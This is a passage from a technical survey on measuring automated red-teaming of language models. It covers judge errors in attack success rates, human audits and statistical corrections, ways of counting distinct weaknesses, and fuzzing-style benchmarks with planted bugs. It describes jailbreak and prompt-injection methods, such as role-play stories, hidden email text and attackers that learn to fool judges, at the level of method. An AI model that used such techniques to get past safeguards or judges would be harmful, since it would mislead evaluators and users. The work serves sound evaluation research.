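| 5% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 99.4% | nearly 100% |

The table assumes that errors are independent across attempts. If one behaviour in a hundred always fools the judge and the others never do, ASR stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes. Real judges probably fall between these two cases.

Missed successes matter less as attempts increase, because the attacker gets more chances to register a success. If an attacker truly succeeds on 10% of attempts and the judge catches only half of those, the measured ASR is 5% with one attempt. With a hundred attempts it is 99%, close to the true value of nearly 100%. At large budgets, false positives are therefore the main worry, and they favour attackers that make many attempts. On HarmBench, for example, Best-of-N needed more calls per success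 than TAP, so the judge had more chances to make a mistake.

The correction formula gives badly wrong results if a tester applies single-response error rates to ASR@K. For the unbreakable target with a recorded ASR of 63%, and a judge with a single-response TPR of 90% and FPR of 1%, the formula gives (0.63 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 70%, when the true ASR is 0%. The error rates have to describe the verdict on a whole behaviour after K attempts, for which the FPR here is 63%.

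### When the attacker optimises against the judge

An attacker that makes more attempts collects more false positives, even if the judge's error rate stays the same. An attacker that learns from the judge's verdicts can also raise that rate. For instance, if the judge wrongly records a success for LLM-Fuzzer, LLM-Fuzzer adds a template to its pool that fooled the judge but didn't work on the target, and later mutations may fool the judge in the same way.

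A false positive rate measured on ordinary responses is therefore unreliable for this kind of attacker. The tester needs to measure it on that attacker's own responses, including ones from late in the search. The judge in *ATTCK-R* both guides the attacker and decides the final score, so it was essential to check its verdicts against human labels. Two annotators labelled 279 conversations from real attacks. The chosen judge scored 86% on F1, which combines precision and true positive rate, while two alternatives scored 66% and 62%.

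Optimising against a flawed judge can still produce real successes. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) describes an attack called IHO that trains on a judge's scores. After people checked the responses the judge flagged, the estimated success rate fell, especially against a target defended with Circuit Breakers. But IHO still clearly outperformed the simpler method it builds on.

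### The Coin Flip study

Schwinn and colleagues collected the largest set of human labels discussed here for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). They ran five attacks on 100 HarmBench behaviours: repeated sampling of the plain request, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR. GCG-REINFORCE is a version of GCG that uses the judge's score to guide its search. The targets were Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27B Gemma model and Qwen3 32B.

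A classifier called StrongREJECT scored the responses, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. They used a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and counted a response as harmful if it scored 3 (partial compliance) or higher. The labels measure willingness to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful.

Only 1,437 of the labelled responses, or 22%, were harmful, so more than three-quarters of the successes that StrongREJECT recorded in this pool were false. The paper prints 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but these percentages must be reversed. It also reports that the number of responses falls from level 1 to level 5, which would be impossible if the harmless levels, 1 and 2, held only 22% of them.

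Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. The average accuracy across all judges was only slightly better than guessing (the paper gives 57% in one place and 53% in another).

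A different threshold for JailJudge wouldn't have helped much. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probability that JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

The judge's errors changed the ranking of attacks on Gemma 3 1B. Best-of-N, which used up to 10,000 attempts per request, went from the highest ASR to the lowest when Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision on that attack.

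People labelled only the responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, so these numbers leave out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. If 90% of all responses were such refusals, and a judge got all of them right and about 55% of the rest, its overall accuracy would be about 95.5%. The "coin flip" describes a hard, selected set of responses, but that set matters because recorded successes come from responses that some judge has flagged.

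The study also can't measure how many successes StrongREJECT missed. For a single attempt, ASR multiplied by precision equals TPR · α, which is lower than the true success rate α whenever the judge misses a success. If StrongREJECT missed more successes from one attack than from another, the corrected ranking could be wrong too.

Multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision suits a test that stops at the first recorded success, but it underestimates an attack that has several recorded successes on the same behaviour. At a precision of 22%, one recorded success has a 22% chance of being real. If the errors are independent, ten recorded successes have a 92% chance of including at least one real one. Best-of-N's fall to last place is therefore strong evidence against trusting a single flagged response, but weaker evidence that Best-of-N is the worst of the five attacks.

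Schwinn and colleagues' classification of attacks is also debatable. They list PAIR among the methods that work independently of judge feedback, but they also describe it as refining its prompts with feedback from a judge. In that respect, PAIR belongs with GCG-REINFORCE.

### Auditing the judge for each attacker

The most direct remedy is for people to label a random sample of each attacker's responses, without seeing the verdict or knowing which attacker produced them. Sampling recorded successes and recorded failures separately makes good use of their time, because one group is often much larger than the other. For one attempt per behaviour, the estimate is

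α = ASR · a + (1 − ASR) · b,

where a is the judge's precision and b is the share of recorded failures that were really successes. Suppose an attacker has an ASR of 20%, and people find that 70 of 100 recorded successes are real, along with 2 of 100 recorded failures. The estimate is 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.02, or 15.6%. At two minutes per response, labelling 200 responses for each of two attackers would take about 13 hours.

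A sample drawn this way does not give the TPR or FPR directly, and it is easy to divide by the wrong total. In *PISmith* (2026), which presents a prompt-injection attacker, two annotators labelled 200 responses without seeing the judge's decisions. They agreed with each other on all 200 and with the judge on 196. In the other four, the judge had accepted a partial or ambiguous success. The paper gives 2% as an upper bound on the judge's false-positive rate, but 2% is the four errors divided by all 200 responses. The FPR is the four errors divided by the number of real failures. If a quarter of the sample were real failures, the FPR would be 8%.

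Ruling out missed successes over many attempts takes far more labels. If people read 300 unflagged responses and find no real successes, the true share of successes among unflagged responses could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. With 100 unflagged responses per behaviour, a 1% share would mean at least one missed success in 63% of behaviours. Reading more of the responses that scored just below the judge's threshold is more efficient, provided the tester weights the results to account for each response's chance of selection.

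Human labels also have limits. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 responses and discussed every disagreement, but only 132 ended up clearly safe or clearly harmful. The sample deliberately included many responses on which judges had disagreed, so the proportion of clear cases would be higher in ordinary use. A team still has to decide how to count partial compliance before labelling starts, since two attackers may differ mainly in how much of it they elicit.

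### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a small number of accurate human labels to correct the bias in a judge's much larger set of verdicts. It estimates the judge's average error from the responses that people also labeled, then subtracts that error from the judge's overall success rate. Suppose the judge marks 60% of 10,000 responses as successes. On a random sample of 200 that people also label, the judge marks 61% as successes and the people mark 50%. The judge's rate is 11 points too high on that sample, so the PPI estimate is 60 − 11, or 49%.

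A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ:

α = human rate on the labelled sample + λ · (judge's rate on all other responses − judge's rate on the labelled sample).

A λ of 1 gives ordinary PPI. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimises the variance, so a nearly useless judge gets a λ close to 0 and the estimate relies on the human labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. Their formulas give these 95% margins of error for 200 random human labels, when half of the attempts truly succeed and the number of verdicts is very large:

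| Method | TPR 0.90, FPR 0.30 | TPR 0.95, FPR 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±8.9 points | ±3.4 points |
| PPI | ±6.0 points | ±3.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.5 points | ±3.0 points |

With the weaker judge, the Rogan-Gladen correction is worse than ignoring the judge, and PPI++ gains little. A good judge more than halves the margin of error. Lee and colleagues give a more encouraging example for the Rogan-Gladen correction, in which about 200 labels reduce the full width of the confidence interval to less than 10 points. But in their example, the judge's false positive rate and the measured attack success rate are both 30%, so the corrected rate is zero and the interval is short partly because it cannot extend below zero.

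Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because it stays unbiased when the labelled responses and the test responses contain different proportions of successes, provided the judge's true and false positive rates are the same in both sets. A team could then measure a judge once and reuse the result, but these rates are likely to differ between attackers whose successes and failures look different.

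*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting for judge errors can make a comparison worse. Mistral Large judged the answers of two models to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero. The judge's TPR − FPR was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, and the correction divides by TPR − FPR, so a small value magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was still far too high.

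Those were exam answers, not attacks, but the same arithmetic applies. A comparison of attackers therefore needs separate labels for each attacker, and the report should give the judge's TPR and FPR for each, with confidence intervals. When TPR − FPR is close to zero, no formula can correct the result, and the money is better spent on more human labels or a better judge.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) offers another method for when human labels are very scarce. The method estimates the success rate and the judge's error rates together, but allows only error rates that are plausible given the human labels. It accepts some bias in exchange for less variance. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. This gain depends on the judge's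 confidence being informative, which a tester should first check on the labelled sample.

All of these methods also work for ASR@K if the unit is a behaviour instead of a response. A human labeller then has to judge whether any of the K responses was a real success, so one label may require reading 100 responses.

### Changing the test to make errors rarer

A tester can also reduce errors before any correction by using one judge to guide the search and another to score the results. An attacker then gains from fooling the first judge only if the second makes the same mistake. Using two judges requires an extra judge call for each response, and the judges may share weaknesses. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated an experiment by Huang and colleagues, choosing the best response with a separate scoring model instead of the final judge lowered the ASR only modestly. The two models had the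 same kind of training, so the modest drop could mean either that there were few false positives to exploit or that both models made similar ones.

The Coin Flip data suggest that shared mistakes are common. On responses that all the other judges got wrong, three of the judges were right only 17% to 30% of the time. Neither a majority vote nor running a judge at temperature 0 would fix errors like these. The scoring judge should at least come from a different developer than the search judge, and people still need to audit it.

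Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several recorded successes per behaviour instead of stopping at the first. If the judge's precision is 50%, collecting five instead of one raises the chance that at least one is real from 50% to 97%. This takes more calls to the target, particularly on hard behaviours. The calculation also assumes that the judge's errors are independent, and five near-copies of one misleading response are hardly better evidence than one.

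Judges' average accuracy rose to 70% on ReliableBench, a set of the 41 behaviours they handled best. This selection makes the verdicts more trustworthy but changes what the test measures, because it leaves out behaviours that are hard to judge, which may be among the most important. A team that uses such a set can claim only that one attacker is stronger on behaviours that are easier to judge.

In agent tasks, a program can often check the outcome directly, for example by looking for the private document in the attacker's inbox. Such a check gives the same result every time, and persuasive text from the attacker can't change it. But someone has to build the test environment and write a check for each behaviour, and a check finds only what its designer anticipated. One that looks for an attached file will miss an agent that pastes the document's contents into the message. Before the comparison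 starts, the tester should try each check on a few known successes and failures, including partial ones.

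## Counting distinct weaknesses and using coverage as a substitute

Even if the judge makes no mistakes, a thousand successes may reveal only one weakness. An attacker that finds a role-play story that works on the target can reword it, rename the characters and attach it to a hundred harmful requests. ASR counts all hundred behaviours, but the developer may have only one problem to fix. An attacker that breaks ten behaviours in ten unrelated ways would score far lower, but its results would tell the developer more. To count weaknesses, a tester needs a rule for deciding when two successes exploit the same one.

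### Nine patches for 57,142 crashes

The fuzzer AFL calls a crash unique if its path through the program includes a branch that no earlier crash took, or leaves out one that every earlier crash took. This can count one bug more than once, because many paths can lead to the same bug. For example, if a function always crashes and the program can reach it by two branches, AFL reports two unique crashes.

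AFL's rule counted 57,142 unique crashes in cxxfilt, but Klees and colleagues traced nearly all of them to nine fixes. They assigned each input to the code change that stopped it from crashing the program. Because one change can fix several bugs, they also read the changes and split one that contained five separate fixes. About 100 inputs matched none of the nine fixes.

The overcount affected the comparison between fuzzers too. AFLFast found more "unique" crashes than AFL (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but only slightly more bugs per run (p = 0.066). Three of the nine bugs produced 98% of the crashing inputs, and every run found those three. Another bug accounted for two inputs across all the runs. The runs therefore differed mainly in which rare bugs they found, and a total dominated by the common bugs barely reflects these differences.

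Stack hashing is a better rule, but still a poor one. When a program crashes, its call stack lists the functions that were running, each called by the next one down. A stack hash turns the top few functions into a label, and the tester treats crashes with the same label as one bug. Klees and colleagues hashed the top three functions and got 595 labels for the nine bugs, including 362 for a single bug.

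Stack hashes also merged crashes with different causes. About 16% of the labels covered more than one bug. This can happen when two faulty functions corrupt the same piece of text and the program crashes later, while printing it. One of the nine bugs had no label of its own, so a tester who kept one crash per label could have thrown away every crash it caused. Comparing more functions reduces this merging but splits single bugs across more labels.

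### How red-teamers group successes

A language model has no history of small patches to check against, so red-teamers group attacks by their wording, their category or the actions they lead to.

*PersonaTeaming* (2025) measures how varied prompts are in two ways. The first is 1 minus Self-BLEU, where Self-BLEU is the overlap in short word sequences between prompts. The second is the average distance between the embeddings of successful prompts. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Neither measure counts the weaknesses the prompts exploit. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that varied embeddings don't guarantee varied attack styles or types of harm.

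An attacker's success rate can rise while the variety of its prompts falls. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker with a reward for success alone and tested it on 26 behaviours, with eight prompts for each. Across three training runs, the success rate on the first prompt rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, while the average distance between prompts for the same behaviour fell to 61–63% of its starting value. That average includes failed prompts, so some of the lost variety may have been among them.

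A grid of categories is easier to interpret. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) crosses ten risk categories, such as fraud, with ten attack styles, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt, and a new prompt replaces it only if a judge finds that the new one draws a less safe response from the target. After 2,000 rounds against each of two Llama models, about 92% of the cells held a successful prompt.

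That doesn't amount to 92 weaknesses, because one role-play story could fill ten cells, one for each risk category. The labels may also be wrong. Rainbow Teaming picks a cell, then has a model write a prompt for it, but doesn't use a classifier to confirm that the prompt belongs there. Samvelyan and colleagues left out the classifier partly because such classifiers can be inaccurate. One of their two success measures checks that the response fits the risk category, but neither checks the attack style.

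Totals also depend on how many prompts a cell may hold. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every prompt that passes its quality filter, so its raw total is bound to look larger than Rainbow Teaming's. For a fair comparison, *RainbowPlus* also tests two versions limited to one prompt per cell.

For agents, the tester can group attacks by trajectory, the sequence of tools the agent uses. For example, leaking a password by email and leaking it in a social media post are different trajectories. In *SIRAJ*, Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) generated test cases one after another, asking each time for a trajectory unlike the earlier ones. This produced an average of 28.4 different trajectories per agent and risk category, compared with 15.6 from a simpler generator and 5.8 from a fixed benchmark.

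SIRAJ's lead over the fixed benchmark comes mostly from quantity, because SIRAJ had 30 test cases per agent and category and the benchmark had about seven. When Zhou and colleagues cut SIRAJ's set to the same size, its average fell to 6.6. SIRAJ's lead over the simpler generator is more convincing, because both wrote 30 test cases. But all these figures describe test cases before any attack has succeeded, so they measure how varied the plans were.

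*ASPIRE* (2026) counts only confirmed vulnerabilities, and classifies them by consequence, injection method and the place where the attacker put the injection. One of its summaries is the Gini-Simpson index,

1 − Σ pₖ²,

where pₖ is the share of findings in category k. It gives the probability that two findings drawn at random (with replacement) belong to different categories. Suppose attacker A has 50 findings in each of two categories, and attacker B has 90 in one category and one in each of ten others. A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.19, although B reached 11 categories and A reached two. The index is useful for spotting an attacker that repeats itself. For breadth, the plain number of categories is better.

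Novelty scores measure how far a finding is from known attacks. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* compares each finding with the starting prompts and with public attack patterns. Two novel findings can still be the same as each other, so a novelty score doesn't replace grouping. The paper's results also show that the total number of findings is a poor measure of breadth. The attacker made 47 findings across all six of the paper's risk categories when a rule forced the search to cover them all, and 44 findings in only two categories without the rule.

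### The threshold can choose the winner

Any rule based on similarity needs a threshold above which two successes count as the same. Suppose attacker A has ten successes in two families of five. Prompts in the same family have a similarity of 0.90, and prompts from different families have a similarity of 0.60. Attacker B has six successes, and every pair has a similarity of 0.70. If the tester puts two prompts in one group whenever their similarity reaches the threshold, the counts are:

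| Threshold | Groups for A | Groups for B | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 6 | A |
| 0.80 | 2 | 6 | B |
| 0.65 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | Tie |

The winner changes twice even though the attacks stay the same. A high threshold such as 0.95, which Tava uses to identify near-duplicates, works well for removing trivial rewordings but is far too strict for counting causes.

A better way to set the threshold is to have people label a few hundred pairs of successes as the same trick or different tricks, before anyone knows which attacker the choice will favour. The tester should then pool both attackers' successes and group them together, which also identifies the weaknesses that only one attacker found. If the ranking changes between thresholds that fit the labels, the tester can't tell from the data which attacker found more distinct weaknesses. The grouping rule also affects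 any estimate of how many weaknesses remain unfound.

### Fixing one cause and replaying the attacks

Similar wording is only indirect evidence that successful attacks share a cause. The closest equivalent to the cxxfilt experiment is to fix one cause, replay every successful attack and see which ones stop working.

This works best when the developer can trace the cause to a specific part of the system. Suppose an email assistant passes hidden text in incoming messages to the model. The developer can strip out the hidden text, change nothing else and rerun the attacks to see which ones stop working. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* replays its confirmed findings to rate several defences, including request filters and access controls. Such records could also show which findings the same defence stops.

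A block can hide a weakness without fixing it, though. If the assistant loses permission to email outsiders, every attack that relies on such an email fails, whatever trick it used. Klees and colleagues similarly worried about code changes that happened to stop a crash without fixing the bug, so they added their extra checks for memory errors.

Retraining is a much less clean test of whether two attacks share a cause than a code patch is. After Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Rainbow Teaming's prompts, it also resisted attacks that were not in the training data. This is good for safety but makes causes harder to count. If training on role-play prompts also stops an encoded attack, one fix has stopped both attacks even though they had different causes. The model may also have become more likely to refuse everything, so the tester needs to check that it still answers harmless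 requests.

Chance can also make a weakness look fixed. A prompt that works one time in five will fail three replays in a row 51% of the time, even if nobody has fixed anything. Getting that below 5% takes 14 replays. The tester should also replay each prompt the same number of times on the unchanged model.

Retraining would be more informative if the tester compared its effects on role-play and coded prompts. The tester could train a copy of the model on some of the successful role-play prompts and hold back the rest. If the success rate of the held-back role-play prompts falls from 80% to 10% while the coded prompts stay at 80%, the role-play prompts probably share a weakness. If both fall to 10%, the tester still can't tell whether the two kinds of prompt exploit different weaknesses.

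### Code coverage

Counting distinct weaknesses is slow, and it gives no basis for comparison when neither attacker succeeds. Fuzzing researchers often use code coverage instead, which is how much of a program a fuzzer's inputs have run. They usually measure it by counting the branches reached, where a branch is one of the routes the program can take at a decision.

Coverage matters because a fuzzer can't find a bug in code that it never runs. But running the code may not expose the bug. A line that divides by the width of an image crashes only when the width is zero. A fuzzer could run that line a million times with other widths and miss the bug, even though the line would count as covered.

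Klees and colleagues found that nearly half of the 32 papers they reviewed measured coverage. They accept it as a secondary measure but want bugs to come first. *UNIFUZZ* (2020) found that most correlations between line coverage and unique bugs were below 0.60, which supports their caution. However, Paaßen, Surminski and colleagues (2021), in *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!*, note that UNIFUZZ separated bugs by the last three stack frames, so its bug counts are themselves doubtful.

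Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, counted bugs more carefully. They ran each of ten fuzzers on each of 24 programs 20 times, for 23 hours per run, which took about 13 years of processor time. The fuzzers produced 341,595 bug reports, which software reduced to 409 groups. Two engineers then removed the remaining duplicates by hand, leaving 235 bugs.

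Coverage and bugs had an average correlation of 0.91. But when Böhme and colleagues ranked the ten fuzzers by coverage and again by bugs, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.50. When two fuzzers had statistically significant differences on both measures, the one that did better on coverage did worse on bugs in about 11% of programs. With a much stricter significance threshold (p ≤ 0.0001) for both measures, that fell to 4%. When only the coverage difference had to meet the stricter threshold, it was 18%. A tester who has only coverage data can apply the stricter threshold only to coverage, so even a tiny p-value doesn't make it safe to choose a fuzzer that way.

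### How both results can be true

The correlation of 0.91 is between total coverage and total bugs over the course of a campaign, when neither total can go down, while the ranking compares different fuzzers at the same moment.

Suppose fuzzer A has covered 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 branches at three points in a run and has found 1, 2 and 3 bugs. At the same points, fuzzer B has covered 1,050, 1,150 and 1,250 branches and has found 0, 1 and 2 bugs. Coverage and bugs are perfectly correlated for each fuzzer, yet at every point B has covered more branches than A and found fewer bugs. A correlation within each fuzzer therefore doesn't show that the fuzzer with more coverage finds more bugs.

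One fuzzer can find more bugs than another with the same coverage, possibly because reaching code is not enough to trigger a bug in it. In the first 15 minutes, the fuzzers had already reached most of the branches they would cover in 23 hours, so many later discoveries came with only a small rise in coverage.

Four years later, Böhme and three other researchers found another explanation: bug counts are themselves unreliable. In *In Bugs We Trust?*, Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026) split a set of test programs into random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. They did this thousands of times, using the 2022 data from FuzzBench and new runs on Magma, a benchmark with known bugs.

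| Ranking on one half, compared with the other half | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage with coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs with bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage with bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage on one half of the programs predicted the fuzzers' bug ranking on the other half better than bug counts did. Bugs are so rare there that how well a single program happens to suit a fuzzer can move that fuzzer several places in the ranking. When each side had only one program, the two bug rankings had a correlation of 0.07, close to random. On Magma, a benchmark built specifically for comparing fuzzers by bugs, coverage had practically no advantage.

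A standard correction for noise divides the last row by the square root of the product of the other two. It gives 0.89 for Magma and 1.13 for FuzzBench. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the correction is only a rough guide, but it suggests that noise causes much of the disagreement between coverage and bugs.

This is the strongest evidence for using coverage as a substitute. The figures in the first row show only that coverage ranks fuzzers consistently, which a measure can do even if it is unrelated to how many weaknesses they find.

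Ranking by coverage also takes less computing time. On FuzzBench, Madadi and colleagues found that a coverage ranking of fuzzers after one hour had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the ranking after 23 hours. The bug ranking took 21 hours to get that close to its final order.

### Would a diversity score predict what an attacker finds?

These results don't automatically transfer to red teaming. A program's code determines its branches, but people choose the categories in a grid, and a model may have weaknesses that fit none of them. Scores based on wording have a worse problem, because an attacker that sends random text would score as extremely diverse.

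*OpenRT* (2026), a red-teaming framework, compares the diversity of attacks with their success rates and finds that more diverse methods don't always succeed more often. Mousetrap succeeded on 97.5% of requests to GPT-5.2 with a diversity score of 0.17, while TreeAttack, one of the more diverse methods, succeeded on 11%. Diversity therefore measures something that success rate doesn't, but this comparison can't show whether it measures the number of distinct weaknesses.

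One of OpenRT's results should make testers cautious about variety scores. Rainbow Teaming, which was designed to produce variety, scored below 0.001 because its prompts were nearly identical across requests. PAIR, which just refines a prompt for each request, scored 0.79. Either OpenRT's version of Rainbow Teaming did not work as intended, or the score misses the kind of variety that Rainbow Teaming produces. Reading a sample of the prompts would help testers determine which explanation is right.

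The method of Madadi and colleagues is a more direct test. A tester would run several attackers on a set of targets and randomly split the targets into two halves. On one half, the tester would rank the attackers by the substitute measure, such as the number of grid cells with a success. On the other half, the tester would rank them by how many distinct weaknesses they found, counting only weaknesses that were confirmed by people or planted in advance. The substitute is useful if it predicts the second ranking about as well as a weakness count from the first half would. It should also predict that ranking better than ASR, which the tester already has. Ten targets is a sensible minimum, since Böhme and colleagues found that with only five programs, the agreement between coverage and bugs ranged from negligible to very strong.

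Even without such a test, a coverage measure has some value against a well-defended target. If two attackers both fail on every behaviour, they both have a success rate and a weakness count of zero, but a record of the risk categories and attack styles they tried still shows which one searched more broadly. Fuzzing researchers often face this situation. In the 2022 study, seven of the 24 programs had no bugs found by any fuzzer.

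An attacker can easily inflate the record, though, by trying every category badly. The record also favours attackers that aim for breadth. Rainbow Teaming would have an unfair advantage on its own grid, and an attacker built to pursue one serious behaviour would look weak on any grid. Paaßen and colleagues similarly object that overall coverage is an unfair measure of fuzzers that concentrate on particular parts of a program.

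A tester can limit these problems by basing the grid on the target's real risks before the comparison and having someone check that the prompts belong in their cells. The tester should also report cells where an attacker succeeded separately from cells it only tried. If the attackers found weaknesses, the number of distinct, confirmed ones should decide the comparison, with coverage as supporting evidence.

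## Benchmarks with planted or already known weaknesses

Counting distinct weaknesses shows which attacker found more, but not what both missed. To measure misses, testers need a target with a list of known weaknesses. Fuzzing researchers have made such targets by planting new bugs in programs or putting back old ones, and AI researchers have started to train models with hidden faults for attackers to find.

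Suppose a target has 20 planted weaknesses, and an attacker reports 15 weaknesses, 12 of them planted. Its recall, the share of planted weaknesses it found, is 60%, and it missed eight. The other three reports may be false alarms or real weaknesses that nobody planted, so a person has to check them. Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues (2016), in *LAVA*, complained that testers of bug-finding tools usually just ran a tool to see what it found, so they could measure neither misses nor false alarms.

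A list also lets the tester measure time to discovery, in hours or attempts. A run that ends without finding the weakness has no discovery time, and leaving such runs out makes a poor attacker look fast. If attacker A finds a weakness in all ten of its runs, after 40 attempts on average, and attacker B finds it in only two, at attempts 5 and 15, B's average is 10. Survival analysis avoids this error by estimating S(t), the probability that the weakness is still undiscovered after t attempts. The Kaplan-Meier estimator multiplies one factor for each discovery up to t:

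S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the number of runs that find the weakness at the i-th discovery time, and nᵢ is the number still searching just before it. Suppose five runs are each capped at 100 attempts. One finds the weakness at attempt 10, one crashes at attempt 20, one finds the weakness at attempt 40, and two reach the cap. S(40) is 4/5 × 2/3, or 0.53, so the estimated chance of discovery within 40 attempts is 47%.

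### Injecting bugs automatically

Collecting real bugs by hand is slow. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues cite a set of 14 well-documented bugs that took about six months to assemble. Their system, LAVA, can add a bug to a small program in about 15 seconds.

1. LAVA runs the program on a sample file and tracks what happens to each byte. It looks for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses, so that changing them doesn't alter the program's path.
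2. It finds a later point in the same run where the program reads or writes memory.
3. It adds code that sends this read or write to the wrong place if the unused bytes equal a particular number.

Every bug therefore comes with an input that triggers it, which is the sample file with a few bytes changed.

The best-known set made this way is LAVA-M, which has 2,265 bugs in four small Unix utilities. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues ran two unnamed tools on each utility for five hours. A fuzzer found 16 bugs, and a symbolic execution tool, which works out mathematically what input would lead the program down a given path, found 27. Each tool missed about 99% of the bugs, a rate that can be calculated only because there is a full list of them.

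The list doesn't show which tool is better, though, because 2,136 of the bugs are in one utility, `who`. The symbolic execution tool found 18 of those and the fuzzer found none. If each utility counts equally, average recall is 11% for the fuzzer and 5% for the symbolic execution tool, which reverses the ranking. A red-teaming benchmark with most of its weaknesses in one target would have the same problem.

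The DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC), a contest between automated security systems, produced another widely used benchmark set. Security experts wrote its small programs with the bugs already in them, according to Geng, Li and colleagues (2020) in *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities*, though *SoK* classes the bugs as artificially injected, like LAVA's. CGC supplies an input that triggers each known bug but no tool for telling which bug caused a new crash, so the tester has to work that out.

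### Putting old bugs back

In *Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) reintroduced 118 real bugs that developers had already fixed into current versions of seven widely used open-source programs. For each bug, they worked out which code changes to undo, wrote a condition that is true only when an input triggers the bug, and added a small monitor to check it. They did all this by hand because they expected an automated method to make more errors and produce fewer usable bugs.

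The monitors let Magma separate three outcomes. A fuzzer reaches a bug when the program runs the faulty code, triggers it when the input meets the bug's condition, and detects it when the fuzzer identifies the resulting behavior as faulty. Every fuzzer reached one bug in the cryptography library openssl within ten seconds, but triggering it took up to 20 hours on average. Another bug, in the image library libpng, makes two requests for the same information return different values. The program doesn't crash, so an ordinary fuzzer can trigger this bug without detecting it.

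The same distinction would be useful in red teaming. Suppose a tester plants a weakness in an email assistant by removing the step that strips hidden text from incoming messages. The attacker reaches the weakness when its hidden text gets to the model, and triggers it when the assistant follows that text. The judge may or may not detect this. Logging all three events would show whether an attack scored as a failure never reached the model, reached it but had no effect, or worked but wasn't detected by the judge.

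The monitor must not help the attacker. Hazimeh and colleagues wrote their checks without branches, because an ordinary "if" statement would have added a branch to the program and guided fuzzers that search for new branches towards the check. In red teaming, a label such as "planted test" in a file that the attacker can read would give similar help.

Seven fuzzers each ran on Magma ten times for 24 hours and ten times for seven days. In the 24-hour runs, they together reached 74 of the 118 bugs and triggered 43. Only 54 of the bugs had an input proving that they could be triggered, and later changes to a program can make a restored bug impossible to trigger. The fuzzers' combined recall is therefore 36% on all the restored bugs or 80% on the proven ones. Hazimeh and colleagues say that performance can be measured with confidence only on the proven bugs.

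Lists of known weaknesses also go out of date. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera et al., 2026) reports that 57 of the 138 bugs in a later version of the benchmark no longer applied because the programs around them had changed. The paper's updated benchmark has 127 bugs, and three fuzzers triggered 43 of them in 24 hours. A list of weaknesses in an AI model may become outdated faster, after a single round of retraining.

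### Do planted bugs behave like real ones?

Magma and LAVA-M rank the same fuzzers very differently. On LAVA-M, Hazimeh and colleagues found that AFL++ triggered 936 bugs over ten runs and AFL triggered five. On Magma, the two performed about equally on most programs. LAVA-M has only one type of bug, which depends on matching an exact number in the input, and AFL++ has features for finding such numbers. AFL++ also triggered 48 bugs in a utility with 44 listed bugs, so even a list of planted bugs can be incomplete.

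*Industrial Oriented Evaluation of Fuzzing Techniques* (2021) reports a similar result for QSYM, a fuzzer that also uses symbolic execution. QSYM detected 82 times as many LAVA-M bugs as AFL, but had no comparable lead on real bugs in a Google test suite.

Geng and colleagues looked for the causes by comparing artificial bugs with 80 real vulnerabilities. To reach a bug, an input often has to match particular values in the program. In LAVA-M, 92% of these values were 32-bit integers, compared with 17% for the real vulnerabilities, where single characters were the most common type. The programs also transformed about 62% of the real inputs before they reached the bug, for instance by converting them to another data type, whereas LAVA's triggers are often direct copies of the input. CGC was closer to the real vulnerabilities on both measures, probably because people wrote it.

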